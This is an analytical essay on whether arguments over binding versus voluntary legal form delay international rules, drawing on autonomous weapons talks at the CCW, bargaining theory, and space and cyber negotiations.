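# Binding or voluntary: disputes over legal form in arms control, climate and AI negotiations

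## Treaties, declarations, codes and standards, and the claim to be tested

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, diplomats announced a compromise on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Seven states had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty, while the United States, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported, had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The compromise, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), gives an expert group two years to draft a text and leaves the decision on whether it will be binding until the end.

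Governments can record common rules in several types of document, all of which are called instruments, whatever their legal force. An instrument's legal form is its type and the legal force that goes with it, and its substance is what its rules require, forbid or permit. Disagreements about legal form, or form disputes, recur in negotiations on arms control, climate and, more recently, AI, and they often start before the parties have settled the substance. An onlooker may well suspect that the parties are arguing about the wrong thing and, as a result, failing to write rules they could have agreed on.

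### The types of instrument

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and ...", "whatever its particular designation". An agreement titled an accord, a charter or a protocol can therefore be a treaty, depending on whether the parties meant international law to govern it.

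Where the parties have not made that plain, lawyers look for signs of it. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, points to the final clauses, which cover ratification and entry into force and would make no sense in a document without legal effect. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, add that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

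A treaty binds the states that accept it, and under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention* they must perform it "in good faith". According to Abbott and colleagues, a state that breaches a treaty bears legal responsibility whether or not any of its officials meant to break the rule. It owes the injured state reparation, by restoring the earlier situation if it can and otherwise by money or an apology. The injured state may also take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. Bodansky notes that many treaties, perhaps most, are legally binding even though they provide no court to apply them and little enforcement.

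A protocol is a treaty that adds to an earlier one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, has five protocols, each for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the CCW as a framework convention, a treaty with general duties and institutions to which states add detailed rules later.

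In a political declaration, governments state a common position or undertaking without intending to create a legal obligation. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both sides of the Cold War made commitments on security and human rights. The parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations, as treaties are. Such a text is politically binding. A government that breaks its public commitment violates no law, so other governments cannot bring a legal claim, but they may protest and apply pressure. That pressure can be considerable. Bodansky cites an American statute that provides for trade sanctions against states that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have violated any law.

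A code of conduct is a set of expected behaviours, usually voluntary, for states or companies. The G7 group of large economies has one, the Hiroshima Process code, for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Governments agreed the code but companies are supposed to follow it, so a company may break a code it did not agree to. Marco Pasqua finds in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that compliance with such voluntary instruments depends on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance, and that firms may ignore them when commercial pressure is strong enough.

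A technical standard is a detailed specification or test method that experts agree on in a standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to govern its own use of AI. A company that does not follow a standard only loses the right to claim that it does, unless a law or contract requires it to follow the standard. In that case, the company breaks the law or contract, even though the text of the standard is the same.

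### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting instruments into "binding" and "voluntary" hides differences that Abbott and colleagues describe along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that international law governs their conduct under it. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines what they must, may or may not do. Delegation is the degree to which states have authorized third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the others.

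Two environmental instruments show that a text's legal force does not determine its precision. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a binding treaty, but states wrote most of its substantive commitments in general language, closer to exhortation than command, and created no independent body to apply them. Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, contains detailed norms on many issues, but its drafters clearly intended it not to be legally binding. A government would find more guidance in Agenda 21, but it could base a legal claim against another state only on the ozone convention, where it would have trouble finding a provision definite enough to sue on. In 1987 states supplemented the convention with the Montreal Protocol, whose rules on ozone-depleting substances are both binding and exact.

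Precise rules are not necessarily strict either. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55.

Bodansky also distinguishes the legal form of a treaty as a whole from the obligation in any one provision. That obligation depends on the provision's wording, above all on whether the drafters chose "shall" or "should". A treaty can contain both, as the Paris Agreement on climate does. Knowing that an agreement is a treaty therefore does not help much in deciding whether its targets are binding.

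### One rule in four forms

The table shows a hypothetical rule for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, written as a treaty article, a line in a political declaration, an item in a code of conduct and a clause in a technical standard.

| Form | Wording | If a company releases an untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. | The company's home state, if it has accepted the treaty, may be in breach of international law. |
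| Political declaration | We resolve that developers in our countries should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. | The home government faces criticism from the other signatories. |
| Code of conduct | Developers should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. | The company faces criticism; its government has broken no promise. |
| Technical standard | The developer shall run the listed tests on the final version of the model, repeat each ten times, and record every result above the stated threshold. | The company cannot claim to meet the standard. |

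The treaty places the duty on the state. Most governments would need a domestic law to extend it to companies, and many would need their legislature's approval before joining. Other parties gain a legal claim, though perhaps a weak one. Abbott and colleagues state the general rule that only an injured state has standing to complain, so a reckless release that hurt nobody abroad might go unanswered unless the treaty set up its own complaints procedure.

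In the declaration, the government makes the same promise as in the treaty, but the promise creates no legal claim and, in most countries, does not need the legislature's approval. The code moves the duty from the government to the company. The standard changes the substance. It replaces "dangerous capabilities" with a list of tests and a threshold, which engineers can apply directly, but it omits the words "before release". "Shall" now states only what a developer must do to claim conformity. A legislature could make the tests compulsory before release by requiring a certificate under the standard.

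Under all four versions, a company could still release the model after a bad test result. This is a gap in substance that no choice of legal form would close.

### Mandates, consensus and square brackets

A mandate is a decision by governments on what a negotiating body may produce and by when. Under the 2023 mandate for the autonomous weapons talks, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's CCW meeting, an expert group was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left the legal form open. The group had ten days of meetings a year and was to finish preferably by the end of 2025. Negotiators under such a mandate work substance-first, drafting the rules or technical methods before anyone decides what force these will have.

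Form-first is the opposite order, in which the mandate itself settles legal form. In October 2026 the seven states proposed a mandate of this type, under which the group would negotiate for twenty-five days in 2027 and then submit a draft protocol. A protocol is a treaty, so that word would have settled legal form before the first session. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a rival text from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer kept the word "protocol" and allowed one more year. The mandate from the November conference uses "instrument" instead.

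Under consensus, a meeting adopts a text only if no participating state objects, whereas in a vote the minority loses. On 29 October 2026, by Løvold's account, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on AI weapons. In the CCW three weeks later, any one of 128 parties could have stopped a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), this tends to pull any deal towards a low common denominator. The rule also covers procedure, so a state can block the agenda before discussion of the subject begins.

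Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed. A draft of the invented treaty article might read: "Each Party [shall] [should] ensure that developers test [advanced] AI models for dangerous capabilities [before release]." The first two brackets hold alternatives that differ in legal obligation. The other two concern which models the rule covers and when the tests must happen. The chair's job is to get the brackets removed. The *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the talks from the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, describes the method for the expert group's March 2026 session. Delegations would comment on the draft one box at a time, and the chair would then direct them to the points where they disagreed.

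Brackets also let delegations trade concessions. A delegation may accept "shall" if "before release" is deleted, or accept a strict rule if the verb is "should". Under consensus, each delegation can keep its bracket until the last night of negotiations.

### The claim and its four premises

The suspicion that arguments about legal form cost the world rules can now be put more exactly. Displacement is the case in which a form dispute prevents or delays rules that the parties would otherwise have agreed. The claim is that displacement is common, and that governments would get rules sooner if they wrote the substance or the technical methods first. It rests on four premises:

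1. Form disputes use up negotiating time.
2. Negotiators can separate form disputes from disputes over substance.
3. Leaving form open lets the rules advance.
4. Technical standards produce usable rules sooner.

Negotiating time is certainly scarce. The autonomous weapons group had ten days a year, or thirty days in three years. Records of sessions spent on legal form while a discussable draft was available would support the first premise, as would a deadline that negotiators missed over form alone. Evidence that the time is lost for other reasons would count against it, and there is some. The United Nations (2025) recorded that in November 2025 the parties to the CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps did not even take up the adoption of their agenda because they lacked consensus. The annual CCW meeting that month was cut from three days to one, after none of the three regional groups could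 name a candidate in September to chair it. Neither disruption was on its face about legal form, though a state that opposes a whole subject has good reason to begin by blocking the agenda.

Separability is harder to establish, and the claim depends on it most. A proxy dispute is a dispute over form that stands in for a disagreement over substance and would not go away if form were settled. If most disputes over form are of that kind, setting form aside gains nothing, because the same states will object to the rules themselves. A government's objection to form is real if it rejects a text as a treaty but accepts the same text as a declaration, and not if it rejects both. In Geneva, the American preference for voluntary norms looks at first like an objection to form, whereas Russia, as JURIST also reports, contends that existing law already governs these weapons, which is an objection to having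 any new rules. Bodansky argues that legal form can change how much states are willing to promise. Some will promise more if they trust a binding text to hold the others to it, and some will promise less for fear of locking themselves in. Where that happens, the parties have no fixed substance to agree on before they settle the form.

The CCW's history offers evidence both for and against leaving form open. On 4 September 2026 the expert group, whose mandate did not prejudge the nature of the instrument, adopted its report by consensus, according to its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting, transcribed by the United Nations (2026). The group thus made progress on substance while form was unsettled. Twenty years earlier, the convention's members had worked for five years on mines other than anti-personnel mines and had a set of recommended rules by 2005. But the United Nations record of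 the 2006 review conference shows Austria's delegate, Petritsch, regretting that they had still failed to agree on a protocol. Drafts alone are therefore weak evidence for the premise. Stronger evidence would be cases in which states adopted an instrument based on a text written with form open, and did not reopen the substance once they learned what force it would have.

Technical standards would support the premise if companies or regulators used a test method while governments were still arguing about a treaty on the same subject. Pasqua argues that voluntary instruments in general can keep pace with AI because their makers can revise them quickly, and cites ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of how fast standards bodies can work. But a published standard is not necessarily usable. Abbott and colleagues observe that states sometimes rely on precise, non-binding texts for coordination standards,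 such as a standard plug, which everyone has reason to follow so long as others do. A rule on testing before release lacks this incentive, since a company that skips the tests may reach the market ahead of one that runs them. Standards would count against the premise if they arrived late, if few adopted them, or if they specified how to measure a danger but not how much of it to allow.

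## Why governments argue over legal force before they agree on rules

Governments choose between legal forms often enough to know the consequences of each. The United Nations' treaty database held over fifty thousand agreements by July 2005 (Raustiala 2005, *Form and Substance in International Agreements*). But Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, calls informal agreements, which their parties do not mean to be legally binding, the most common form of international cooperation. Governments reading a draft rule therefore ask what would happen if they or another party broke it, and the answer depends partly on the rule's legal form.

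### What a treaty adds to a promise

Domestic courts can make a company honour a contract or pay for breaking it. No court has the same power over states, and Lipson concludes that "binding" is a misleading word for what a treaty does. A treaty is better understood as a signal. When senior officials make a specific, public promise in the most solemn form available, they stake their state's reputation on keeping it, and a breach makes later partners harder to find. But a government that does not expect to borrow again has little reason to protect its reputation with lenders, and one facing a war or an economic crisis will care less about its long-run reputation. Alliance treaties are thus least reliable at the outbreak of war, when allies need them.

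Governments put less of their reputation at stake in informal agreements than in treaties, and can conclude them faster. SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, took seven years to negotiate, and the U.S. Senate never approved it. In October 1962 the same two governments settled the Cuban missile crisis within days by exchanging letters. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States pledged not to invade the island. The United States also promised to remove its outdated missiles from Turkey and Italy, but only orally, because it worried about how the concession would look.

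Secrecy also has drawbacks. After the Second World War, West European governments agreed to help the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but insisted on keeping their help secret because the embargo was unpopular at home. Congress, unaware of this, passed a law to cut off aid to allies that did not cooperate.

Parties can also amend an informal agreement without returning to their legislatures. Lipson thinks this is most useful when nobody can tell who will gain from the deal in later years. Even very important agreements can be informal for this reason. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, keeps its production quotas informal so that members can change them as the market moves, although few agreements matter more to their economies.

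### The price of credibility

Despite these advantages, governments routinely make agreements that lack some or all of treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring. Guzman (2003) explains in *The Design of International Agreements* why this is puzzling. Promises between states are hard to enforce, so one would expect governments to use every available means of making them credible.

Guzman's explanation depends on who receives the penalty for a breach. A company that breaks a contract pays damages, so the other party gains what the company loses. A state that breaks an agreement mostly loses reputation, which brings the injured state little or nothing, so the penalty is a net loss to the two states together. In principle the state owes reparation, and writing money damages into agreements would remove much of the puzzle. But Guzman finds that governments almost never do this,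 and he does not claim to know why.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of legal form. Two governments promise each other that their developers will test AI models before release. If either breaks the promise, the other loses 6. A government would gain 4 by letting a company skip the tests in a year of mild temptation, and 20 in an emergency. It would lose 2 in reputation by breaking a declaration and 10 by breaking a treaty.

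The government breaks its promise in both situations under the declaration, but only in the emergency under the treaty. In the mild case, the treaty prevents a breach that would have left the two governments a combined 4 worse off (a gain of 4, minus 2 in reputation and 6 in harm). In the emergency, it doesn't prevent the breach and adds 8 to the loss. The governments should therefore prefer the treaty only if mild temptations are more than twice as common as emergencies.

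A government that expects emergencies may thus ask for a non-binding declaration even if it has no objection to the rule. But a treaty that let it suspend the rule in an emergency could give it much the same protection. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a 2013 chapter, compares such clauses, and rights of withdrawal, to insurance policies that let a state join a demanding treaty despite its doubts about the future. For this reason, the chapter treats form and substance as closely linked. A dispute over legal force can turn into one about exceptions, or the other way round.

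### Why a binding agreement may ask for more or for less

Raustiala distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance and from its structure, meaning the arrangements for monitoring states and dealing with those that do not comply. Governments can give up some of one to get another. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes a good example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number and conduct of on-site inspections. So they kept the treaty form but gave up part of the substance, settling for a narrower ban that each could check without entering the other's territory.

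Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure the substance of an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no agreement. Legal force can increase or reduce depth because, as Bodansky noted, it makes some governments promise more and others less. Which effect is stronger depends on how much each government fears the others' cheating compared with its own future difficulties, and theory alone cannot settle that. Raustiala expects strong states to shape commitments to their liking, so the same text may require a great deal of weak parties and very little of strong ones.

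An agreement's legal force does not always match its practical effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was legally binding, but the White House described it as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. The Basel Accord of 1988, on the capital that banks must hold, has no legal force, yet regulators in many countries wrote it into their own rules.

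For the same reason, a good record of compliance does not show that legal force works. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had observed that states generally obey their treaties with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept this, but they compare relying on it to judging a school's music programme by counting its orchestra's wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it chooses easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they avoid spending years on texts they expect to break.

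In one model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts these by 5 percent will hold if each side can threaten two periods of renewed high tariffs after a breach. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Even a threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of the managerial school, would reply that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that punishment does little to fix these problems. That may well be true of existing treaties, but it leaves open whether states would comply with much more demanding ones without stronger enforcement. Depth is also hard to measure because it requires estimating what governments would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues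 admit that their estimate is crude.

Making an agreement a treaty does not guarantee punishment for violations. In a random sample of 234 registered agreements, Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found formal punishment provisions in 33 percent. The share was 46 percent for economic agreements, 17 percent for security and 9 percent for the environment, and the count includes treaties that merely let a state complain to the UN Security Council. Koremenos argues that parties sometimes leave punishment out deliberately while understanding that it may follow, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, a government that fights for a treaty to obtain enforcement may get the treaty and have to negotiate enforcement separately.

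### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

Fearon divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose, although each is tempted to cheat. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees that a long future makes enforcement easier, but finds that it can make bargaining harder. The longer a deal will hold, the more a state gains from good terms, and the more reason it has to hold out for them.

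The model has two states and two possible deals, *x* and *y*. State 1 receives *x* or *y* a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and state 2 receives the remainder. State 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*. Both would rather have either deal than none, and whichever state gives in first gets the deal it likes less. While they wait, having no deal costs them *c₁* and *c₂* a year. Each discounts future benefits at a yearly rate *r*, so a low *r* means that the state cares a good deal about the distant future. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

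(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − (*x* − *y*)]).

Delay therefore grows with the gap between the two deals and shrinks as the cost of having no deal rises. It grows without limit as the discount rate, *r*, approaches zero. In Fearon's numerical example, the gap is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is 63 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the average delay would be two years and the chance 39 percent. These figures are for the model's outcome with the most delay, and the states settle sooner in its other outcomes.

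The logic is easier to see when a deal has a fixed end date. Suppose a deal would end in ten years, and a state would receive 6 a year under its preferred version, 2 a year under its rival's and 0 with no deal. If it gives in today, it receives 20 in total. If it holds out and the rival gives in after *t* years, it receives 6 × (10 − *t*), which is more than 20 if *t* is less than six years and eight months. With these payoffs, for a deal of any length, a state gains by holding out if its rival gives in before two thirds of the term has passed.

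The state cannot know whether its rival will give in. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to do so to justify waiting six months and then accepting the rival's terms if nothing has changed.

| Time until the deal ends | Value of giving in today | Longest wait that pays if the rival then gives in | Chance of success that justifies a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 8 months | 50% |
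| 3 years | 6 | 2 years | 10% |
| 10 years | 20 | 6 years 8 months | just under 3% |

With ten years at stake, even a slim hope of success is reason enough to hold out. If the rival faces the same choice in reverse, it will also hold out, and the two may stay deadlocked for years while together they lose 8 a year.

The example assumes that the state values every year equally, that the end date stays fixed even if talks run late, and that both sides will keep the deal. Waiting is more attractive if the deal is permanent. A state that discounted the future at 10 percent a year could then gain by holding out for up to about eleven years.

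Other assumptions matter more. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and in models where they may offer any compromise and know each other's interests, they typically agree at once. Delay can return when each side is unsure how much the other needs a deal, because each can then show strength by holding out. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others making a deal without it, which should encourage it to settle. A consensus rule removes much of that pressure, because the others would have to move the talks elsewhere to proceed without it.

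Fearon's evidence is suggestive. Governments settle short-lived matters, such as joint intervention in currency markets, fairly quickly, while border disputes, such as Russia and Japan's over the Kuril Islands, last for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority expired. Fearon also names other causes of delay, including complexity and the time it takes to build support at home, and does not claim to have measured how much each contributes.

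In Fearon's model, bargaining depends on how long the parties expect a deal to last and whether they expect each other to keep it, not on its legal force. A treaty is usually harder to amend or abandon than a declaration, so a government may reasonably expect a binding deal to last longer. But legal force and duration don't always go together. Arms control treaties often run for only a few years, so that they cover weapons whose value the parties can foresee. The United States and the Soviet Union kept observing SALT II, which never entered into force, after the date on which it would have expired. The Helsinki Final Act, which is not legally binding, is more than fifty years old. By Fearon's reasoning, a five-year treaty with a right of withdrawal should provoke less holding out than a declaration that everyone expects to govern a subject for decades.

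### Legislatures, precedent, delay and display

Some governments care about legal form because it affects who must approve an agreement. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and Lipson observes that executives everywhere prefer instruments they can control without their legislatures. The United States and the European Community gave up on a competition policy treaty partly because Congress and the member states would have had to approve it. In arms control, Kartchner and Pitman trace growing American interest in non-binding agreements partly to the stalemate over the START II treaty on nuclear arsenals and the Senate's rejection of the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The same concern led the United States to insist on "should" rather than "shall" in one sentence of the Paris Agreement. Legislators may prefer a treaty because an informal agreement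 shifts power to the executive.

A government can accept a rule but resist putting it in a treaty because of the precedent that would set. Diplomats and lawyers regard a treaty as better evidence of what states accept than an informal text, so governments that want to limit the wider implications of an agreement keep it informal. Estranged governments often begin with low-level, informal discussions to avoid appearing to recognise each other's wider claims. A state could likewise agree to restrict one weapon but refuse a treaty for fear that it would become the model for restricting others.

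A government may argue over legal form because it wants delay. In the 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used arms control talks chiefly to win over public opinion. Fearon recounts that Dulles supported the 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection in order to divert pressure for disarmament while the United States pursued an arms race it was winning. In a memorandum that June, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. A government in this position can use an argument over legal form to prolong talks without opposing their purpose.

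Others press for a treaty because they want the most visible commitment they can get. Lipson points out that secret or informal promises do little to warn third parties and bind a government's successors only weakly. Britain and France had secret understandings before the First World War, which could not deter Germany because Germany did not know of them. Koremenos adds that a government may accept the threat of punishment to keep itself from giving in to later pressure at home. Such a government wants the treaty form as well as the terms, so a declaration with identical wording would not be enough.

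### What the theory predicts about time and separability

If disputes over legal form use up negotiating time, Fearon's reasoning implies that they should last longest where the parties expect the agreement to endure, lose little by going without it, and cannot easily be left out. But a state holding out for better terms will do so over whichever term is open. Taking legal force off the agenda may then only move the delay to definitions or exceptions, in which case the hours delegates spend on form overstate the delay that the form dispute causes. A better test would be whether talks speed up when negotiators keep the treaty form but offer a short duration or an easy exit. If they do, the obstacle was fear of a lasting commitment; otherwise, it is more likely to be ratification, precedent or hostility to the rules.

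The theory gives less support to the second premise, that negotiators can separate form from substance. This should be easiest with a government whose only difficulty is getting its legislature's approval, because it can sign the same text as a non-binding declaration. A government that fears being locked in will want shallower commitments or more exceptions if the agreement is binding, so its position on the rules will depend on their legal form. One that wants delay will object to both the form and the rules. Governments do not announce which of these motives they have, and one that is stalling can always blame its legislature.

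The final text does not show why governments chose its legal form either. Martin (2019), reviewing research on informal governance, asks whether states always choose informality or sometimes end up with it because something blocked the formal agreement they wanted. Another test is to offer a government the same text in a legally weaker form. A refusal is good evidence that it objects to the rule. If it accepts, the treaty form may have been its only objection, or it may expect to ignore the text because breaking it would have few consequences.

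## When a dispute about form is really about substance: space, cyber and biological weapons

Governments have already run rough versions of that test in talks on space weapons, cyber security and biological weapons. In each field, some governments have spent decades demanding a treaty while others resisted one, and somebody has also proposed a weaker text. The public record of how governments reacted to those texts offers evidence on the second premise, that negotiators can separate a dispute over form from a dispute over the rules.

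Three checks help to identify a proxy dispute:

1. Does each side's preferred form come with different rules? If one government wants a treaty that bans a weapon and another wants a declaration about announcing launches, agreeing on the form would leave them as far apart as before.
2. Does the objector also reject the rules in a weaker form?
3. Does the objector accept binding form elsewhere on similar matters? A government that has joined treaties on neighbouring subjects has no general aversion to them, so its difficulty probably lies with these particular rules.

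If a government complains that a text is too weak, the second check has to be reversed. It then helps to know whether that government has accepted voluntary rules on the same subject before.

### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, has had the prevention of an arms race in space on its agenda since 1982. A committee on the subject met from 1985 to 1994, but the conference has since been unable to agree on which agenda items to take up, according to the former Canadian disarmament ambassador Paul Meyer in *Dark Forces Awaken* (2017).

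Russia and China submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008, followed by a revised version, the *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2014). The European Union meanwhile worked on a voluntary code of conduct, which it first proposed in 2007. The treaty and the code differed in much more than legal force.

| | Russian and Chinese draft treaty | European Union draft code |
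|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on its parties | Voluntary |
| Main rule | No weapons placed in space, and no threat or use of force against objects there | States refrain from damaging or destroying space objects, except to protect human life, reduce debris or defend themselves |
| Missiles fired at satellites from the ground | Parties may build and test them, but not use them against other parties' satellites | The main rule discourages destructive tests |
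| Checking | Left to a possible later protocol | Exchange of information, consultations and regular meetings |

The draft treaty restricted weapons stationed in space, which Russia and China feared the United States would deploy, but not ground-launched weapons like the one China tested in 2007. The United States objected to that gap and to the lack of verification. Russia and China replied that nobody could verify a wider ban, and that a state forbidden to attack satellites would have little reason to build weapons to do so. This dispute was about what the rules should say, and it would have continued even if both sides had agreed to write a treaty.

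In 2014 Russia also offered part of its proposal in a weaker form, a UN General Assembly resolution that encouraged states to make a political commitment not to be the first to place weapons in space. It passed with 126 votes in favour, 4 against and 46 abstentions. The United States voted against it because it overlooked ground-based weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *US Rejects Russia-Led UN Proposal to Limit Militarization of Space*. The Americans had the same complaint about the treaty. The European Union feared that a promise not to be *first* might encourage states to develop weapons in readiness for someone else's breach. The treaty would have banned all placement, so the two rules were not quite the same, and rejecting one does not strictly prove that a state would reject the other.

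Meyer thinks the deadlock was partly a "proxy battle" of the opposite kind, in which governments argued about the draft while really disagreeing about whether binding arms control was acceptable at all. The United States said it did not oppose space treaties in principle, but it had neither proposed nor endorsed one. In 2015 its ambassador, Robert Wood, contrasted "protracted negotiations" on a binding instrument with voluntary measures that states could adopt soon. But the United States was then a party to New START, a treaty with Russia that limited nuclear arsenals and provided for inspections, so it evidently accepted binding limits that it could check. It may have objected to a binding form in space as well as to the draft's rules, but the form was probably the lesser obstacle.

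The fate of the European code is better evidence, because nearly everyone agreed on its form. Delegates from 109 states met in New York from 27 to 31 July 2015 for what the European Union had intended as the final negotiation. The meeting's Italian chair, Sergio Marchisio (2015), recorded in *Chair's Summary* that a code "should be voluntary and non legally binding". Yet at the start of the week the participants changed the programme so that they would discuss the text but not negotiate it.

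States disagreed over who should negotiate the space code, what it should cover and whether it should mention self-defence. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa called for consensus-based talks within the United Nations, under a new mandate and with no deadlines. Farnsworth reported in *No End in Sight for Space Code* that Russia, China and some developing countries wanted the code to cover only peaceful uses of space, while many others, including the United States, wanted it to prohibit the deliberate creation of debris. Critics warned that a reference to self-defence would open the way to weapons in space.

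Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought these arguments were meant only to delay. In Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015), he conceded that the European drafting had not been inclusive enough, but explained that the European Union had wanted to avoid the UN's consensus rule. His suspicion finds some support in the Russian and Chinese draft treaty, which itself preserved the right of self-defence. But the European Union could easily have tested the critics' complaint about procedure by asking the General Assembly for a mandate that autumn. It did not, so nobody learned whether the critics would have negotiated under the procedure they asked for.

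Legal form itself did some harm by making it hard to find a forum. Marchisio's summary lists the Conference on Disarmament's priority for binding treaties as one of its drawbacks, while the UN committee on peaceful uses of space dealt with civil matters. A voluntary text covering both civil and military activity suited neither forum. But Mallory Stewart, an American official who called the process "unsuccessful" in January 2016, mainly blamed the lack of agreed meanings for terms such as "space weapon" and "peaceful use". Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016) quotes Stewart as preferring to settle definitions first, then reach a political agreement, and perhaps a treaty later.

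Governments eventually established one rule without negotiating it. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites, and Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and others soon followed. That December, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all states to make the same pledge.

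A government can make this kind of pledge alone, without a mandate or a definition of a space weapon. But most governments that made it gave up little. Of the four countries that had by then destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States made the pledge. India abstained on the resolution, and Russia and China voted against it. Russia and China thus rejected a ban on destructive tests even as a political commitment, which meets the second check.

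The wider argument continues in a UN working group that may meet for forty days between 2025 and 2028. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group's mandate refers to both a British-sponsored resolution on responsible behaviour and a Russian one that favours a treaty. The first session, in April 2025, was supposed to get past the divisions between legal and non-legal measures and between rules on behaviour and rules on weapons, but Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) describes a week stuck in the old disagreements. The two divisions largely coincide because the governments that want a treaty also want it to limit weapons.

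Jessica West found that the second session that July made only cautious progress and that procedural compromises kept the process going. At the third session, held in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026, delegations were still setting out their views on existing law. PhilSA (2026), the Philippine space agency, reported that its delegation had restated its position on the use of force and on states' duty to take account of one another's activities.

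The evidence from space therefore suggests that the dispute over legal form was mostly a dispute over which weapons to restrict. Arguing about form took little away from the negotiations, apart from the time the European code lost because it had no suitable forum.

### Cyber security

In cyber security, Russia has long sought a treaty, while Western governments have preferred voluntary norms alongside existing international law. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), six successive UN expert groups discussed the subject from 2004, followed by two working groups open to all states. In 2015 an expert group with American, Russian and Chinese members agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against deliberately damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Russia has accepted voluntary rules but regards them as insufficient.

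Russia would put different rules in a treaty. Russian diplomats speak of "international information security", which covers hostile content as well as attacks on computers. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would cooperate to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. Adherence was to be voluntary, but Western governments still rejected the code because they saw it as a licence for censorship. This is close to a clear result on the second check, since they refused even though the code would have placed no legal obligation on them.

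Both sides also accept binding agreements when they like the contents. The United States and most European countries joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia refused to join and then proposed a UN convention on the same subject, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. In July 2025 BRICS leaders urged every state to ratify it, as Sputnik (2025) reported. Cybercrime is a narrower subject than the conduct of states, and a government may more readily bind itself to prosecute criminals than to restrain its own intelligence services. Even so, Western states do not oppose treaties in general, and Russia does not always support them.

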